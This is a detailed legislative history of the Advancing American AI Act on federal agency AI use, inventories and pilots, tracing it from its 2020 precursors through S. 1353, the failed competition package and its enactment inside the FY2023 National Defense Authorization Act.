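# Legislative History of the Advancing American AI Act, from S. 1353 to the FY2023 National Defense Authorization Act

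## Federal rules on agency AI before S. 1353

The Advancing American AI Act (the Act) is a United States statute on how federal agencies buy, use and disclose artificial intelligence. It was introduced in the Senate as S. 1353 on 22 April 2021, but the bill never had its own floor vote. It became law on 23 December 2022 as sections 7221 to 7228 of the James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023 (the NDAA), the annual defense policy law.

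Members of Congress have introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense laws, and none set up broad regulation of AI.

The Advancing American AI Act places most of its duties on the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that prepares the president's budget and issues binding instructions to federal agencies. The AI in Government Act of 2020 already required OMB to send agencies a memorandum on AI. Section 7224 of the Advancing American AI Act, which appears in the notes to Title 40 of the U.S. Code, requires OMB to consider the principles in Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, and recommendations from a federal advisory commission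 when developing that memorandum.

### The AI in Government Act of 2020

Senators Brian Schatz, Cory Gardner and Rob Portman introduced the first version of the AI in Government Act in 2018. By the end of 2020 Gary Peters and Amy Klobuchar had joined them, bringing the group to three Democrats and two Republicans. Ron Johnson, chairman of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (the Homeland Security Committee), reported the Senate bill of the 2019–2020 Congress, S. 1363, on 1 June 2020, according to the copy in Bill Sponsor's *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020). To report a bill is to send it to the full chamber, usually with a committee report that explains what the bill does and why the committee supports it. Johnson reported S. 1363 with a substitute amendment, which replaces the whole text of a bill.

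The House then passed a companion bill, H.R. 2575, on 14 September 2020 under a procedure that limits debate and needs a two-thirds majority. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, and Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican, had introduced it. All three members who spoke supported the bill, according to the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020). Michael Cloud, a Texas Republican, cited a Deloitte estimate that automation could save the government up to $41 billion a year. President Trump's February 2019 AI order had promoted research, training and technical standards, but Cloud said it did not establish the accountability or governing policies that agencies using AI needed.

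The text became law as part of the year-end funding deal, the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021 (Public Law 116-260), which President Trump signed on 27 December 2020. In a press release from the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Schatz, Gardner, Portman, Peters, Klobuchar Bill To Improve Federal Government's Use*, the five senators announced the text's inclusion in the deal, which they described as "must-pass". The AI in Government Act is Title I of the law's Division U. It keeps the House bill's wording with new section numbers, so Section 102 still opens "In this Act", and the editors of the U.S. Code have added a note that this probably means "this title".

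The announcement lists an advisory board on AI policy and an AI strategy within the wider federal data strategy, but neither is in the statute Congress enacted.

The central provision is section 104(a). It gave OMB 270 days, which ran out on 23 September 2021, to send a memorandum to the head of every agency. OMB had to coordinate with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and consult the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and property. The statute fixed four things for the memorandum to do:

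- inform agencies' policies on acquiring and using AI, and identify the responsibilities of the officials who manage it;
- recommend ways to remove barriers to AI use while protecting civil liberties, civil rights, and economic and national security;
- identify best practices for finding and reducing discriminatory effects and unintended consequences, including policies for identifying the data that agencies use to train AI systems and the data those systems analyze;
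- supply a template for the plans that agencies would then have to write.

OMB also had to publish a draft memorandum for public comment within 180 days, by 25 June 2021. After OMB issued the final memorandum, each agency had 180 days to post a plan for complying with it, or a written determination that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB had to update the memorandum every two years for ten years.

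The agencies' 180 days start only when OMB issues the memorandum, so a late memorandum delays every agency's plan. Section 104 provides neither a fallback date nor a penalty. The memorandum also determines what the plans contain, because the statute requires only that they be consistent with it. McNerney, however, told the House that agencies' governance plans "must address privacy and civil liberties".

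Two other sections concern expertise. Section 103 created an AI Center of Excellence within GSA to advise agencies on acquiring and using AI, bring officials together with industry and universities, and collect and publish information about agencies' AI programs and pilots. A sunset clause set the center to end after five years, in December 2025. Section 105 directed the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, to identify the skills that AI jobs need and to create or update an official job category for them within 18 months. The office also had to estimate how many federal employees held such jobs and forecast how many each agency would need in two years and in five.

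Portman and Peters, the two sponsors who matter most to the later history, went on to lead the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Peters as chairman and Portman as ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. The committee's later press release, *Peters and Portman Bill to Help Improve Federal Workforce's Understanding*, described the 2020 measure as a "Portman-Peters provision".

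### Executive Order 13960

President Trump had signed Executive Order 13960, "Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government" (85 Fed. Reg. 78939), on 3 December 2020, about three weeks before the statute. Neither measure mentions the other, which is unsurprising because the House had settled the statute's wording in September. The two measures gave OMB overlapping assignments. The order gave it 180 days to post a roadmap of the AI guidance it meant to write or revise, with a schedule for consulting the public.

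Section 3 of the order sets out nine principles. An agency's use of AI must be:

1. lawful and respectful of the nation's values;
2. purposeful and performance-driven;
3. accurate, reliable and effective;
4. safe, secure and resilient;
5. understandable;
6. responsible and traceable;
7. regularly monitored;
8. transparent;
9. accountable.

Some of these principles require more than their labels suggest. Under the second, agencies should look for uses whose benefits "significantly outweigh the risks". The third requires each application to be consistent with the uses for which its developers trained it. The seventh calls for regular testing against the principles and a way to switch off a system whose results depart from its intended use. Others are loosely qualified. Documentation should be thorough "as appropriate and to the extent practicable", and disclosure to Congress and the public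 has similar limits.

The inventory requirement in section 5 is more exact. The Chief Information Officers Council, made up of senior technology officials from across the agencies, had 60 days to publish the criteria and format. Each agency then had 180 days to prepare an AI use case inventory, a list of its current and planned uses of AI, and had to prepare a new one every year. It had to share each inventory with other agencies within 60 days of completing it and with the public within 120 days.

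While compiling the inventory, an agency also had to check its existing AI against the order. If it found a conflict, it had 120 days to draw up a plan to fix or retire the application, and a designated official had to approve the plan. The final requirement is weaker, since agencies only "shall strive" to carry out the plans within 180 days, subject to existing resources.

The order excluded a good deal of federal AI. It did not apply to the Department of Defense, agencies or components wholly within the intelligence community, or the independent regulatory agencies. At the agencies it did cover, it excluded AI in defense or national security systems, AI inside common commercial products such as word processors and map software, and AI research and development. The inventory covered only "non-classified and non-sensitive" uses of the remaining AI, and publication was subject to protections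 for privacy and sensitive law enforcement information, so a published inventory could be incomplete.

Section 10 makes the order subject to available funds and states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. An outsider who found an agency's inventory missing or incomplete therefore could not sue under the order.

Executive Order 13960 was also easy to undo, because a later president can revoke an executive order by signing another, whereas repealing a statute takes an act of Congress. President Trump revoked President Biden's much longer 2023 AI order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as "defunct". Executive Order 13960 faced the same risk within weeks of its signing, when President Biden took office on 20 January 2021, before the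 inventories or OMB's roadmap were due.

### The commission's "Key Considerations"

The third text came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in the NDAA for fiscal year 2019 to give it and the president nonbinding advice on AI and national security. HSToday reported that Congress appointed 12 of the commission's 15 members, the secretary of defense two and the secretary of commerce one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission.

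The commission first published its "Key Considerations" in July 2020, in a set of quarterly recommendations, and updated them in an appendix to its final report. The Act cites a further update, *Key Considerations for the Responsible Development and Fielding of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, Young and colleagues, 2021), from April 2021, the month S. 1353 was introduced. The paper's lead author, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, was the commissioner in charge of the work on ethics.

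The document begins with the complaint that agencies find it hard to turn the high-level principles governments had been adopting, including those in Executive Order 13960, into concrete actions. It instead offers practices, which Horvitz and colleagues call "a floor, rather than a ceiling", under five headings: democratic values and the rule of law, engineering, system performance, interaction between people and AI, and accountability and governance. Under each heading, they describe a current problem, list practices that agencies should adopt, and note where good practice does not yet exist and needs research. One of their examples is a military project to identify service members who are close to becoming ineligible for duty. They warn that tools for personnel decisions can reproduce existing biases, as critics had already found in criminal justice and hiring.

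The document was intended for national security agencies, although Horvitz and colleagues say its practices apply more widely. Executive Order 13960, by contrast, exempts the Department of Defense and most of the intelligence community. Anyone using the document for civilian agencies has to adapt it, because a practice written for a battlefield system does not transfer unchanged to one that screens benefit claims.

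By the spring of 2021 the commission was at the height of its influence. On 1 March it had delivered NSCAI's *Final Report*, which all 15 members agreed to and which came with draft legislation and draft executive orders. Congress had already adopted some of the commission's earlier recommendations in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, and the commissioners planned to spend the time they had left getting the remaining recommendations carried out.

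Several NSCAI proposals went beyond what either 2020 measure required. The commission's chapter summary *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* called for a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every department or agency critical to national security, and for ways for people affected by an AI system to appeal. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), the commission also wanted Congress to require risk and impact assessments from the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, welcomed such safeguards but objected in *AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits* (2021) that the commission had proposed no substantive limits on AI use for Congress to enact. The same criticism fits the "Key Considerations", which give advice on building and running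 AI systems well but rule out few uses.

### Where matters stood in April 2021

Almost none of this was in operation when S. 1353 was introduced on 22 April. The main deadlines below are counted from the two signing dates and assume that each body met its deadline.

| Due date | Task | Responsible body | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2021 | Criteria and format for inventories | Chief Information Officers Council | Executive Order 13960, section 5(a) |
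| 26 April 2021 | Plan for the AI job category | Office of Personnel Management | AI in Government Act, section 105(b) |
| 1 June 2021 | Roadmap of AI guidance | OMB | Executive Order 13960, section 4(b) |
| 25 June 2021 | Draft memorandum for public comment | OMB | AI in Government Act, section 104(b) |
| 31 July 2021 | First inventories | Agencies | Executive Order 13960, section 5(b) |
| 23 September 2021 | Final memorandum | OMB | AI in Government Act, section 104(a) |
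| 28 November 2021 | Publication of inventories | Agencies | Executive Order 13960, section 5(e) |
| 22 March 2022 | Plans for complying with the memorandum | Agencies | AI in Government Act, section 104(c) |

OMB had not issued the memorandum by April 2021, but it was not due for another five months. In December 2022, fifteen months after the due date, Congress used the Act to tell OMB what to consider "when developing the guidance required under section 104(a)", which makes sense only if the guidance was unfinished.

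Agencies' duty to inventory their AI uses came only from section 5 of Executive Order 13960, not from any statute, so President Biden could have ended it by signing another order. The word "inventory" does not appear in the AI in Government Act. The closest provision requires the GSA center to collect and publish information about agencies' AI programs, but it does not require agencies to list their own uses.

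## Introduction and committee approval, April to May 2021

Gary Peters, the Michigan Democrat who chaired the Homeland Security Committee, introduced S. 1353 on 22 April 2021. The text as introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Advancing American AI Act* (2021), lists him as the only sponsor. Rob Portman of Ohio, the committee's senior Republican, later cosponsored the bill, and LegiScan's *Advancing American AI Act* classifies it as bipartisan. The Senate referred the bill to Peters's committee, which handles bills on government information and the organization of the executive branch under Senate rules, according to the committee's report on the 2021–2022 Congress, *Activities of the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs* (2023).

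S. 1353 lists five purposes. The first is to spread modern business practices and advanced technology through the government in line with American values, including privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The other four concern getting more out of AI: strengthening American competitiveness, turning research into working applications, testing AI in supply chains, and testing it in areas such as workforce training and the management of agencies' investments. Judging by these purposes, the bill was meant to promote federal AI at least as much as to control it.

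Peters and Portman gave similar reasons for related bills. One would train the federal employees who buy AI. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release, *Peters and Portman Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Help Improve Federal Workforce's Understanding*, presented that bill as a way to teach buyers about AI's risks and benefits and to keep the United States ahead of competitors such as the Chinese government. In the committee's release on another of their bills, the GOOD AI Act, Portman said the government should ensure that its AI systems are "trustworthy and safe", while Peters stressed the security of the data they collect and the privacy of Americans. These remarks concern federal AI in general and do not explain particular clauses of S. 1353.

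### The bill as introduced

The bill would have assigned most of the work to OMB and some to every agency. Its main deadlines ran from the date of enactment.

| Time after enactment | Task | Responsible body |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Memorandum on how agencies should publish information about their AI | OMB |
| 180 days | Revised approval processes for buying and using AI | Department of Homeland Security |
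| 270 days | List of at least five new uses of AI to test | OMB |
| 1 year | First AI use case inventories | Every agency |
| 1 year | Start of five pilot projects | OMB, with the agencies involved |
| 1 year | Process for checking AI contracts | Office of Federal Procurement Policy and Chief Acquisition Officers Council |
| 3 years | An AI capability that agencies could share | OMB, with the agencies involved |

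Section 4 would have added requirements for the guidance memorandum that the AI in Government Act had ordered, which OMB had not yet issued. OMB would have had to set up ways of refining the memorandum continually and consider the views of outside experts and of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency that reviews counterterrorism programs. Existing law required an update every two years for ten years. The bill would still have required the first update within two years of the memorandum, but it would have required later updates at least annually for ten years after that.

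Like the old schedule, the faster one began only when OMB issued the memorandum. Separately, starting 180 days after enactment, OMB would have had to brief the Homeland Security Committee and its House counterpart every year on how it was keeping the guidance current. If OMB had not issued the guidance by then, members could have used the briefings to ask why.

Section 5 of the bill would have put into statute an AI inventory requirement that then rested only on Executive Order 13960. Each agency would have had to list its current and planned uses of AI every year for ten years. The bill also covered more agencies than the order, because it used the Paperwork Reduction Act's definition of "agency," which includes the Department of Defense and the independent regulatory agencies. It did not repeat the order's exclusions for research and for AI inside common commercial products.

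Agencies had to make their inventories public only "to the extent practicable" and subject to laws protecting privacy, law enforcement and national security information. The Department of Defense would therefore have had to prepare an inventory but could have withheld much of it from the public.

While preparing the inventory, an agency would have had to check the AI it already used against OMB's guidance. If an application conflicted with the guidance, the agency would have had to "develop and implement" a plan to bring it into line, or retire it. This requirement was firmer than the order's, under which agencies only had to strive to carry out such plans. The check would have meant little until OMB had written the guidance.

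Under the bill, OMB would also have had to choose a host for a single online directory of all the inventories, intended for the public and "those wishing to do business with the Government". The directory could have helped privacy groups see how agencies use AI and vendors find potential government customers.

The bill set separate rules for only one department, Homeland Security. Its secretary, working with the department's chief privacy officer and its civil rights officer, would have had to revise the processes for approving AI purchases and uses so that they gave "full consideration" to privacy, civil rights and civil liberties. The two officers would have told Congress what extra staff or money this required. The department's inspector general, its internal auditor, would have had to identify the AI training that the auditors needed, including training on the office's own use of AI and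 on how to guard against bias when choosing what to audit or investigate.

For the rest of the government, the bill addressed AI contracts under the heading "Artificial intelligence hygiene". The Office of Federal Procurement Policy, the part of OMB that sets purchasing policy, would have worked with a council of agencies' senior purchasing officials to design a process for these contracts. The process was meant to ensure that they followed OMB's guidance, protected privacy, and addressed who owned and secured the data a contractor handled. The council would have had to update it every two years and brief Congress quarterly until the process was in use. This part of the bill would have expired after ten years.

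Section 6, on pilot projects, is the longest and most detailed part of the bill. It required OMB to identify at least five new uses for "cross-enterprise" AI, meaning systems that combine data held in separate places within one agency or across several. OMB then had to ensure that five pilots began, using commercially available technology. At least one had to concern supply chains and logistics, for example predicting demand for food or medical supplies, or speeding up deliveries after a disaster. At least one other had to come from a more varied group that included training workers, checking compliance with grant rules, automating repetitive analysis and measuring economic and social benefits.

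Joining up separate government databases is an obvious privacy risk, and the bill asked OMB to favor projects that would benefit from techniques designed to reduce it. It named three:

- differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that results reveal little about any one person;
- federated learning, which trains a shared model without collecting the raw data in one place;
- secure multiparty computing, which lets several bodies calculate a joint result without showing one another their data.

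This was a preference, however, and OMB could have chosen pilots that used none of them.

The three-year requirement directed OMB to establish an AI capability that took in data continuously, updated its models in "near real-time", reconfigured itself for different applications and largely eliminated manual data cleaning. It also had to preserve the government's intellectual property rights in the data and output. The bill included no test for whether a system met these requirements.

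Agencies could have paid for the pilots from the Technology Modernization Fund, a central fund for replacing old government systems, and the bill encouraged OMB to waive the usual repayment requirement. Otherwise, section 8 authorized "such sums" as were necessary, without naming an amount. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

The last substantive section expanded two existing alternatives to ordinary procurement, and neither change was limited to AI. The first alternative was a pilot program for buying innovative commercial products through a simplified competition. The bill raised the program's ceiling from $10 million to $25 million, extended it from 2022 to 2027, and defined "innovative" to include any new application of an existing technology. The second was the Department of Homeland Security's power to make "other transactions", which are agreements for research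 and prototypes that fall outside most procurement rules. The bill would have set that power to expire on 30 September 2024.

S. 1353 had no penalties for missed deadlines and gave people affected by a government AI system no new right to challenge it. It relied mainly on briefings to Congress and publicity for enforcement. In May, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote in *Schumer Bill Would Dramatically Increase AI Funding* (2021) that the proposal, by then also part of a larger package, would "incrementally improve" transparency and accountability in government AI. EPIC criticized the package as a whole for lacking critical safeguards for federal AI.

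### The committee meeting of 12 May 2021

The Homeland Security Committee took up the bill on 12 May, 20 days after Peters introduced it. Peters offered a substitute amendment, and the committee adopted it, as modified, by unanimous consent.

The substitute seems to have tied the bill more closely to existing AI policy. The introduced text mentions neither Executive Order 13960 nor the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. A machine-written summary on the legislative tracking site BillTrack50, which appears to describe the version the committee reported, mentions both as things to consider in the guidance for agencies. According to the summary, OMB would develop the safeguards for AI contracts, a job the introduced bill gave to the procurement office and the council of purchasing officials. The Department of Homeland Security would develop policies and procedures instead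 of revising its approval processes, as the introduced bill required. The inventories, pilots and wider purchasing powers remain. An automated summary is poor evidence for exact wording, but the two added references are specific enough to suggest a real change from the April text.

Ron Johnson, the Wisconsin Republican, then offered Johnson Amendment 1. It failed 6 to 8, with Portman joining the Democrats against it. Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, had filed four amendments and Peters had filed one more, but neither offered them. The committee then ordered the bill reported, 11 to 3. Johnson, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Josh Hawley of Missouri voted no.

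The committee had 14 members, seven from each party, so these totals account for everyone. All six Republicans other than Portman must have supported Johnson's amendment. Portman's vote was not decisive, because a tie would also have defeated the amendment. The disagreement did not turn most of the committee's Republicans against the bill. Three of the six who had supported the amendment, Scott, James Lankford of Oklahoma and Mitt Romney of Utah, voted for the bill without it.

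The public bill histories do not describe Johnson's amendment or include any reasons the three senators gave for voting no. Bill Sponsor's *Advancing American AI Act* and LegiScan record only that the committee approved the bill with a substitute. It is unclear from the votes whether the opponents objected to the bill's cost, its new duties for agencies, its purchasing powers or something else.

### The late committee report

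After a committee votes to order a bill reported, the chairman must file it before it can go to the full Senate. Peters filed S. 1353 on 19 December 2022, more than 19 months after the vote, and the bill then went onto the Senate's calendar of business as number 669. Senate Report 117-270, the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advancing American AI Act* (2023), carries the same date, although the Government Publishing Office published it the following year.

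Peters was able to move his and Portman's AI training bill faster than S. 1353. The committee approved the training bill on 4 August 2021, and he filed the report on 5 October, according to the action history on LegiList. The Senate passed it in December. When the committee later described its work on the ethical use of AI in its activities report, it mentioned the training law and a closed roundtable with experts in May 2022, but not S. 1353.

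Other bills were also delayed. According to LegiList, the committee approved one in November 2021 and Peters reported it on 13 December 2022. The Congressional Record's *Reports of Committees* (2022) shows that he reported several more two days later, including S. 1350, a bill on managing national risks that the committee had also approved in May 2021. Senate report numbers rose from 248 to 270 between 13 and 19 December. The committee appears to have been filing its overdue reports before the Congress ended on 3 January 2023, when every unfinished bill would lapse. The delay is therefore weak evidence that anyone had been holding up S. 1353 in particular.

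By 19 December 2022, the stand-alone bill was largely unnecessary. The Senate had passed the NDAA, which included the Advancing American AI Act, on 15 December, and the president signed it on 23 December.

That order of events limits what the report can show about legislative intent, meaning what Congress understood a law to do when it passed it. Courts that consult committee reports on an unclear provision usually do so because members could have read them, or relied on colleagues who had, before voting. No senator could have relied on Senate Report 117-270 when voting on the defense act, because the report came after the vote. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to rely on a committee report from a later Congress because nobody voting on the original statute could have been informed by it. Senate Report 117-270 is somewhat better evidence than that report, since the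 committee that had worked on the bill issued it during the same Congress, before the president signed the law.

A second difficulty is that the report accompanies S. 1353 as the committee amended it, while Congress enacted the text in the NDAA. The report can help show what the committee thought a sentence meant if that sentence is the same in both versions, but where the wording changed before enactment, the report explains language that never became law.

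## From the Senate competition package to the defense act, June 2021 to December 2022

During the 19 months when S. 1353 awaited its committee report, its supporters tried to enact the same proposal inside two much larger packages, first the United States Innovation and Competition Act of 2021 (USICA) and then the NDAA. USICA, which failed, was a collection of technology, trade and foreign policy measures meant to help the United States compete with China.

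Congress often replaces the text of a bill with different legislation, so a bill's number and original title may not reflect what it became. Six bills are relevant here.

| Bill | What it carried | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1260 | USICA, the Senate's competition package | Passed the Senate in June 2021; the House never took it up |
| H.R. 4521 | The America COMPETES Act, the House's competition package | Each chamber passed its own version; negotiators never agreed on a joint text |
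| H.R. 4346 | At first, the budget for Congress itself | Became the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022 |
| S. 4543 | The Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill | Never had a Senate vote |
| H.R. 7900 | The House's defense bill | Passed the House in July 2022; the Senate began work on it but did not finish |
| H.R. 7776 | At first, water projects | Became the NDAA in December 2022 |

### The competition package

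S. 1260 began on 20 April 2021, two days before S. 1353, as a bill to expand federal research funding. Its sponsors were Chuck Schumer of New York, the Senate majority leader, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican. On 18 May Schumer offered a substitute amendment that combined their bill with proposals from several Senate committees. The Homeland Security Committee, which had approved S. 1353 six days earlier, contributed Division D, titled the "Securing America's Future Act".

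The AI provisions are in sections 4201 to 4207 of S. 1260, within Division D's title on cybersecurity and AI. Other parts of the division would have tightened rules favoring American-made goods in federal purchasing, restricted federal use of Chinese drones and banned TikTok from government devices.

The Senate passed USICA on 8 June 2021 by 68 votes to 32, with 19 Republicans in favor. Senators had agreed in advance that it would need 60 votes, according to LegiList's *United States Innovation and Competition Act of 2021* (2021). The vote was the first time the full Senate had approved the AI proposal, which took up a few pages of a very long bill.

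In the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's press release, *Peters Provisions to Strengthen National Security and American Competitiveness Pass Senate*, Peters singled out his work on cyberattacks, medical supplies and American manufacturing. The release covered the AI provision last, describing it as a way to build partnerships with business and preserve an American advantage over the Chinese government. It did not mention the inventories or the privacy safeguards.

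USICA then stalled in the House. Its trade section changed tariffs, and the Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House. House committees also preferred their own research bills to the Senate's. In November 2021 Schumer proposed adding USICA to that year's defense bill. After Republicans objected, he dropped the idea and agreed with Speaker Nancy Pelosi to negotiate a joint text.

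The House first needed a package of its own, H.R. 4521. On 2 February 2022 it agreed by 219 votes to 203 to the terms for debating the bill, according to VoterVoice (2022), and two days later it passed the bill by 222 to 210. The bill was broader than the Senate's package in some respects and much more partisan. Its provisions included money for semiconductor factories, an engineering biology program, changes at the Department of Homeland Security and financial rules for cannabis businesses, according to the summary in Vote Smart's *America COMPETES Act of 2022* (2022).

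In March the Senate replaced the text of H.R. 4521 with a version of USICA and sent it back, which allowed formal negotiations to begin among more than 100 members of Congress. On 30 June Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, threatened to end Republican support for the package if Democrats continued with a separate climate, tax and health care bill. Congressional leaders then gave up on reconciling everything and separated out the parts with the most support, mainly subsidies for chip factories and programs for scientific research.

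They put these into H.R. 4346. By 25 July, its supporters were calling it the "bipartisan chips and innovation bill" (Congressional Record, 2022). President Biden signed it as the CHIPS and Science Act on 9 August 2022.

Negotiators left the agency AI rules out of that law. Its three divisions deal with semiconductors, research, and security funding for the Supreme Court. Portman tried to restore at least one other part of Division D, the Safeguarding American Innovation Act, which was meant to protect federally funded research from foreign governments. According to the Congressional Record, he filed it as amendment 5158 to H.R. 4346, but it did not become part of the law either.

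Other parts of Division D had already become law by then, but the AI provisions still needed another bill. The infrastructure law of November 2021 included versions of the division's rules on American-made materials, its rules on protective equipment, and its fund for responding to major cyberattacks, the three subjects Peters had singled out in June.

### The text reaches the defense bill

The AI provisions do not seem to have been part of either chamber's original defense bill for fiscal year 2023. The Senate Armed Services Committee reported S. 4543, the *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023*, in July 2022. The bill has four divisions: the Department of Defense, military construction, nuclear security programs at the Department of Energy, and funding tables. None covers the civilian agencies that S. 1353 mainly concerned.

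The House passed its own bill, H.R. 7900, on 14 July by 329 votes to 101. The bill included a block of homeland security measures, sections 6701 to 6751, which the House and Senate negotiators later described only as changes to Department of Homeland Security measures. The negotiators also credited the House with the final version of a large group of sections that includes the Advancing American AI Act, but the Act's headings and numbering suggest that it came from the Senate.

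The act's path is easiest to trace from the Senate in autumn 2022. Jack Reed, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and James Inhofe, its senior Republican, had drafted amendment 5499 as a substitute for the House bill. Reed submitted it on 15 September and formally proposed it on 11 October, according to BillSponsor's *Senate Amendment 5499 to House Bill 7900* (2022), which counts 950 amendments to the substitute.

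Reed also submitted a batch of amendments for other senators on 11 October. The Congressional Record's *Amendments Submitted and Proposed* (2022) lists 34 of them, on subjects including the Coast Guard and foreign affairs. Amendment 6464, from Peters and Portman, would have added a division of Homeland Security Committee bills to the substitute, with the Advancing American AI Act as sections 5221 to 5228.

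In the contents list in the Congressional Record (2022), the AI provisions come between a measure on recommendations from government auditors and one on electric vehicles in the federal fleet. The same division included bills on global catastrophic risks, security at places of worship and the creation of a public website for reports to Congress.

The contents list is good evidence that this was the source of the enacted text. It lists eight sections for the AI Act, from the short title and purposes to an exception for the intelligence community. The enacted law has the same eight headings in the same order, with each section number raised by 2,000, so section 5221 became section 7221. The match makes a separate origin very unlikely, though the wording within sections may have changed.

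Defense One's *AI Tops Proposed Tech Amendments for the 2023 NDAA* (2022) reported that month that Peters and Portman had submitted the bill for inclusion and that the amendment would create "AI data libraries". No heading in the AI Act mentions such libraries, so the reporter may have been describing the agency inventories or a different bill.

Senators did not vote on amendment 6464. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which here means only that it was on file and a senator could bring it up later. Few senators were in Washington, as the chamber was holding only brief pro forma sessions until 14 November, after the midterm elections. Inside Cybersecurity's *Sens. Reed and Inhofe offer revised defense policy measure* reported that the real debate would follow in November.

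That debate never took place. Instead, the leaders of the two Armed Services Committees worked out a final text in private, starting from the House bill and the Senate substitute. They released it on 6 December.

### A water bill becomes the defense act

Congress normally settles differences between two versions of a bill in a conference committee, a temporary panel of members from both chambers. The panel writes a statement explaining its choices and a conference report containing the final text, which each chamber must accept or reject as a whole. Both chambers must pass the bill before a conference can take place. The Senate had passed neither S. 4543 nor H.R. 7900, so the defense bill could not go to conference. The lobbying firm Lewis-Burke Associates called the December text "conferenced", which was only loosely true.

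Congress could also pass the defense act through H.R. 7776, a bill on rivers, harbors and other water projects. The House had passed that bill in June 2022 and the Senate had passed an amended version in July, but the two chambers had not yet settled their differences. The House could therefore accept the Senate's version with a further amendment containing the entire defense act. If the Senate agreed to that amendment without changes, the bill would go straight to the president.

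This was also quicker than starting again with a new bill, which opponents in the Senate can usually delay twice, first over whether to take it up and then over whether to pass it. A bill that the House returns with an amendment avoids the first delay. The water projects stayed in the final law, as Division H.

On 8 December, the House adopted House Resolution 1512, which replaced the text of H.R. 7776. It used the same fast procedure as for the AI in Government Act in 2020, with 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments. The vote was 350 to 80, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *Congress Releases, House Passes Conferenced FY 2023 National Defense Authorization Act* (2022).

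The Senate took up the bill the following week. Under an agreement of 15 December, printed in the Congressional Record's *James M. Inhofe National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), senators could offer two more named amendments. One was from Dan Sullivan, an Alaska Republican, and the other from Ron Johnson and Ted Cruz. Johnson had voted against S. 1353 in committee, but this amendment concerned service members discharged for refusing a Covid-19 vaccine. The Senate adopted neither and approved the House text 83 to 11 the same day. President Biden signed it on 23 December 2022 as Public Law 117-263.

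S. 1353 stayed on the Senate calendar and expired with the Congress on 3 January 2023, eleven days after its main ideas became law.

### The joint explanatory statement

The negotiators published an explanation of their work, although there had been no conference. Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, put it into the Congressional Record on 8 December as the *Explanatory Material Statement Submitted by Mr. Smith of Washington* (2022). Under Section 5 of the NDAA, it has the same effect in carrying out the law as the statement that accompanies a conference report.

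Its authors never mention the Advancing American AI Act by name. They deal with sections 7221 to 7228, the Act's entire text, in a single entry that also covers dozens of unrelated sections. The entry has three short parts:

- the House bill, in sections 6701 to 6751, would change certain Department of Homeland Security measures;
- the Senate amendment, in sections 5001 to 5248, would do something similar;
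- the final agreement includes "the House provision with modifying amendments".

This description of the Act is misleading. Most of the Act's duties fall on OMB and on agencies across the government, and only some concern the Department of Homeland Security. The entry also appears under the heading for Title LXXI, on homeland security, although the Act is in Title LXXII. The negotiators credit the House with the final version, but the AI provisions match the Senate amendment.

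The Senate section numbers are more useful because they run from 5001 to 5248, exactly the range of Peters and Portman's division in amendment 6464. The negotiators defined "the Senate amendment" as the modified version of Reed and Inhofe's substitute, so the division had probably been added to the substitute by then.

One discrepancy complicates that reading. The negotiators rejected a House proposal on the cybersecurity of commercial satellites and wrote that the Senate amendment had "no similar provision". But Peters and Portman's division contained a Satellite Cybersecurity Act, which included a section headed "Report on commercial satellite cybersecurity". Either the negotiators made a mistake or they were working from a version that someone had changed without renumbering it. Either way, the statement is an unreliable guide to where individual provisions came from.

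The negotiators chose to be brief about this part of the law. Elsewhere in the statement, they gave separate entries to a laboratory that studies chemical threats and to a rejected proposal to waive citizenship fees for relatives of Purple Heart recipients. The statement contains no reasons for the AI inventories or pilot projects.

### The case for and against using the NDAA

The main argument for attaching the proposal to the defense bill is that it worked. Fiscal year 2023 was the 62nd consecutive year for which Congress enacted a defense authorization, according to the Congressional Research Service report *FY2023 National Defense Authorization Act* (McGarry, 2023). Few other policy bills pass so reliably. Members of both parties want to authorize military pay and weapons programs before the year ends, and that pressure helps any measure in the final text become law.

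The Senate Armed Services Committee acknowledged the practice in its *Summary of the Fiscal Year 2023 National Defense Authorization Act*, writing that the bill "also serves as a legislative vehicle" for measures from outside the committee's field. Timing also mattered for Peters and Portman, because S. 1353 would expire in January 2023, when Portman was retiring from the Senate, and a new bill would have needed a new lead Republican.

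Critics object that the practice lets members pass their own projects with little scrutiny. The Foundation for Middle East Peace tracked the Senate's proposed amendments that autumn because many affected policy toward the region. It complained that many "have nothing to do with the underlying bill" and that all served the "pet issues" of particular members. The group was writing about foreign policy, but rules for civilian agencies' software are at least as far from the usual subjects of a defense bill.

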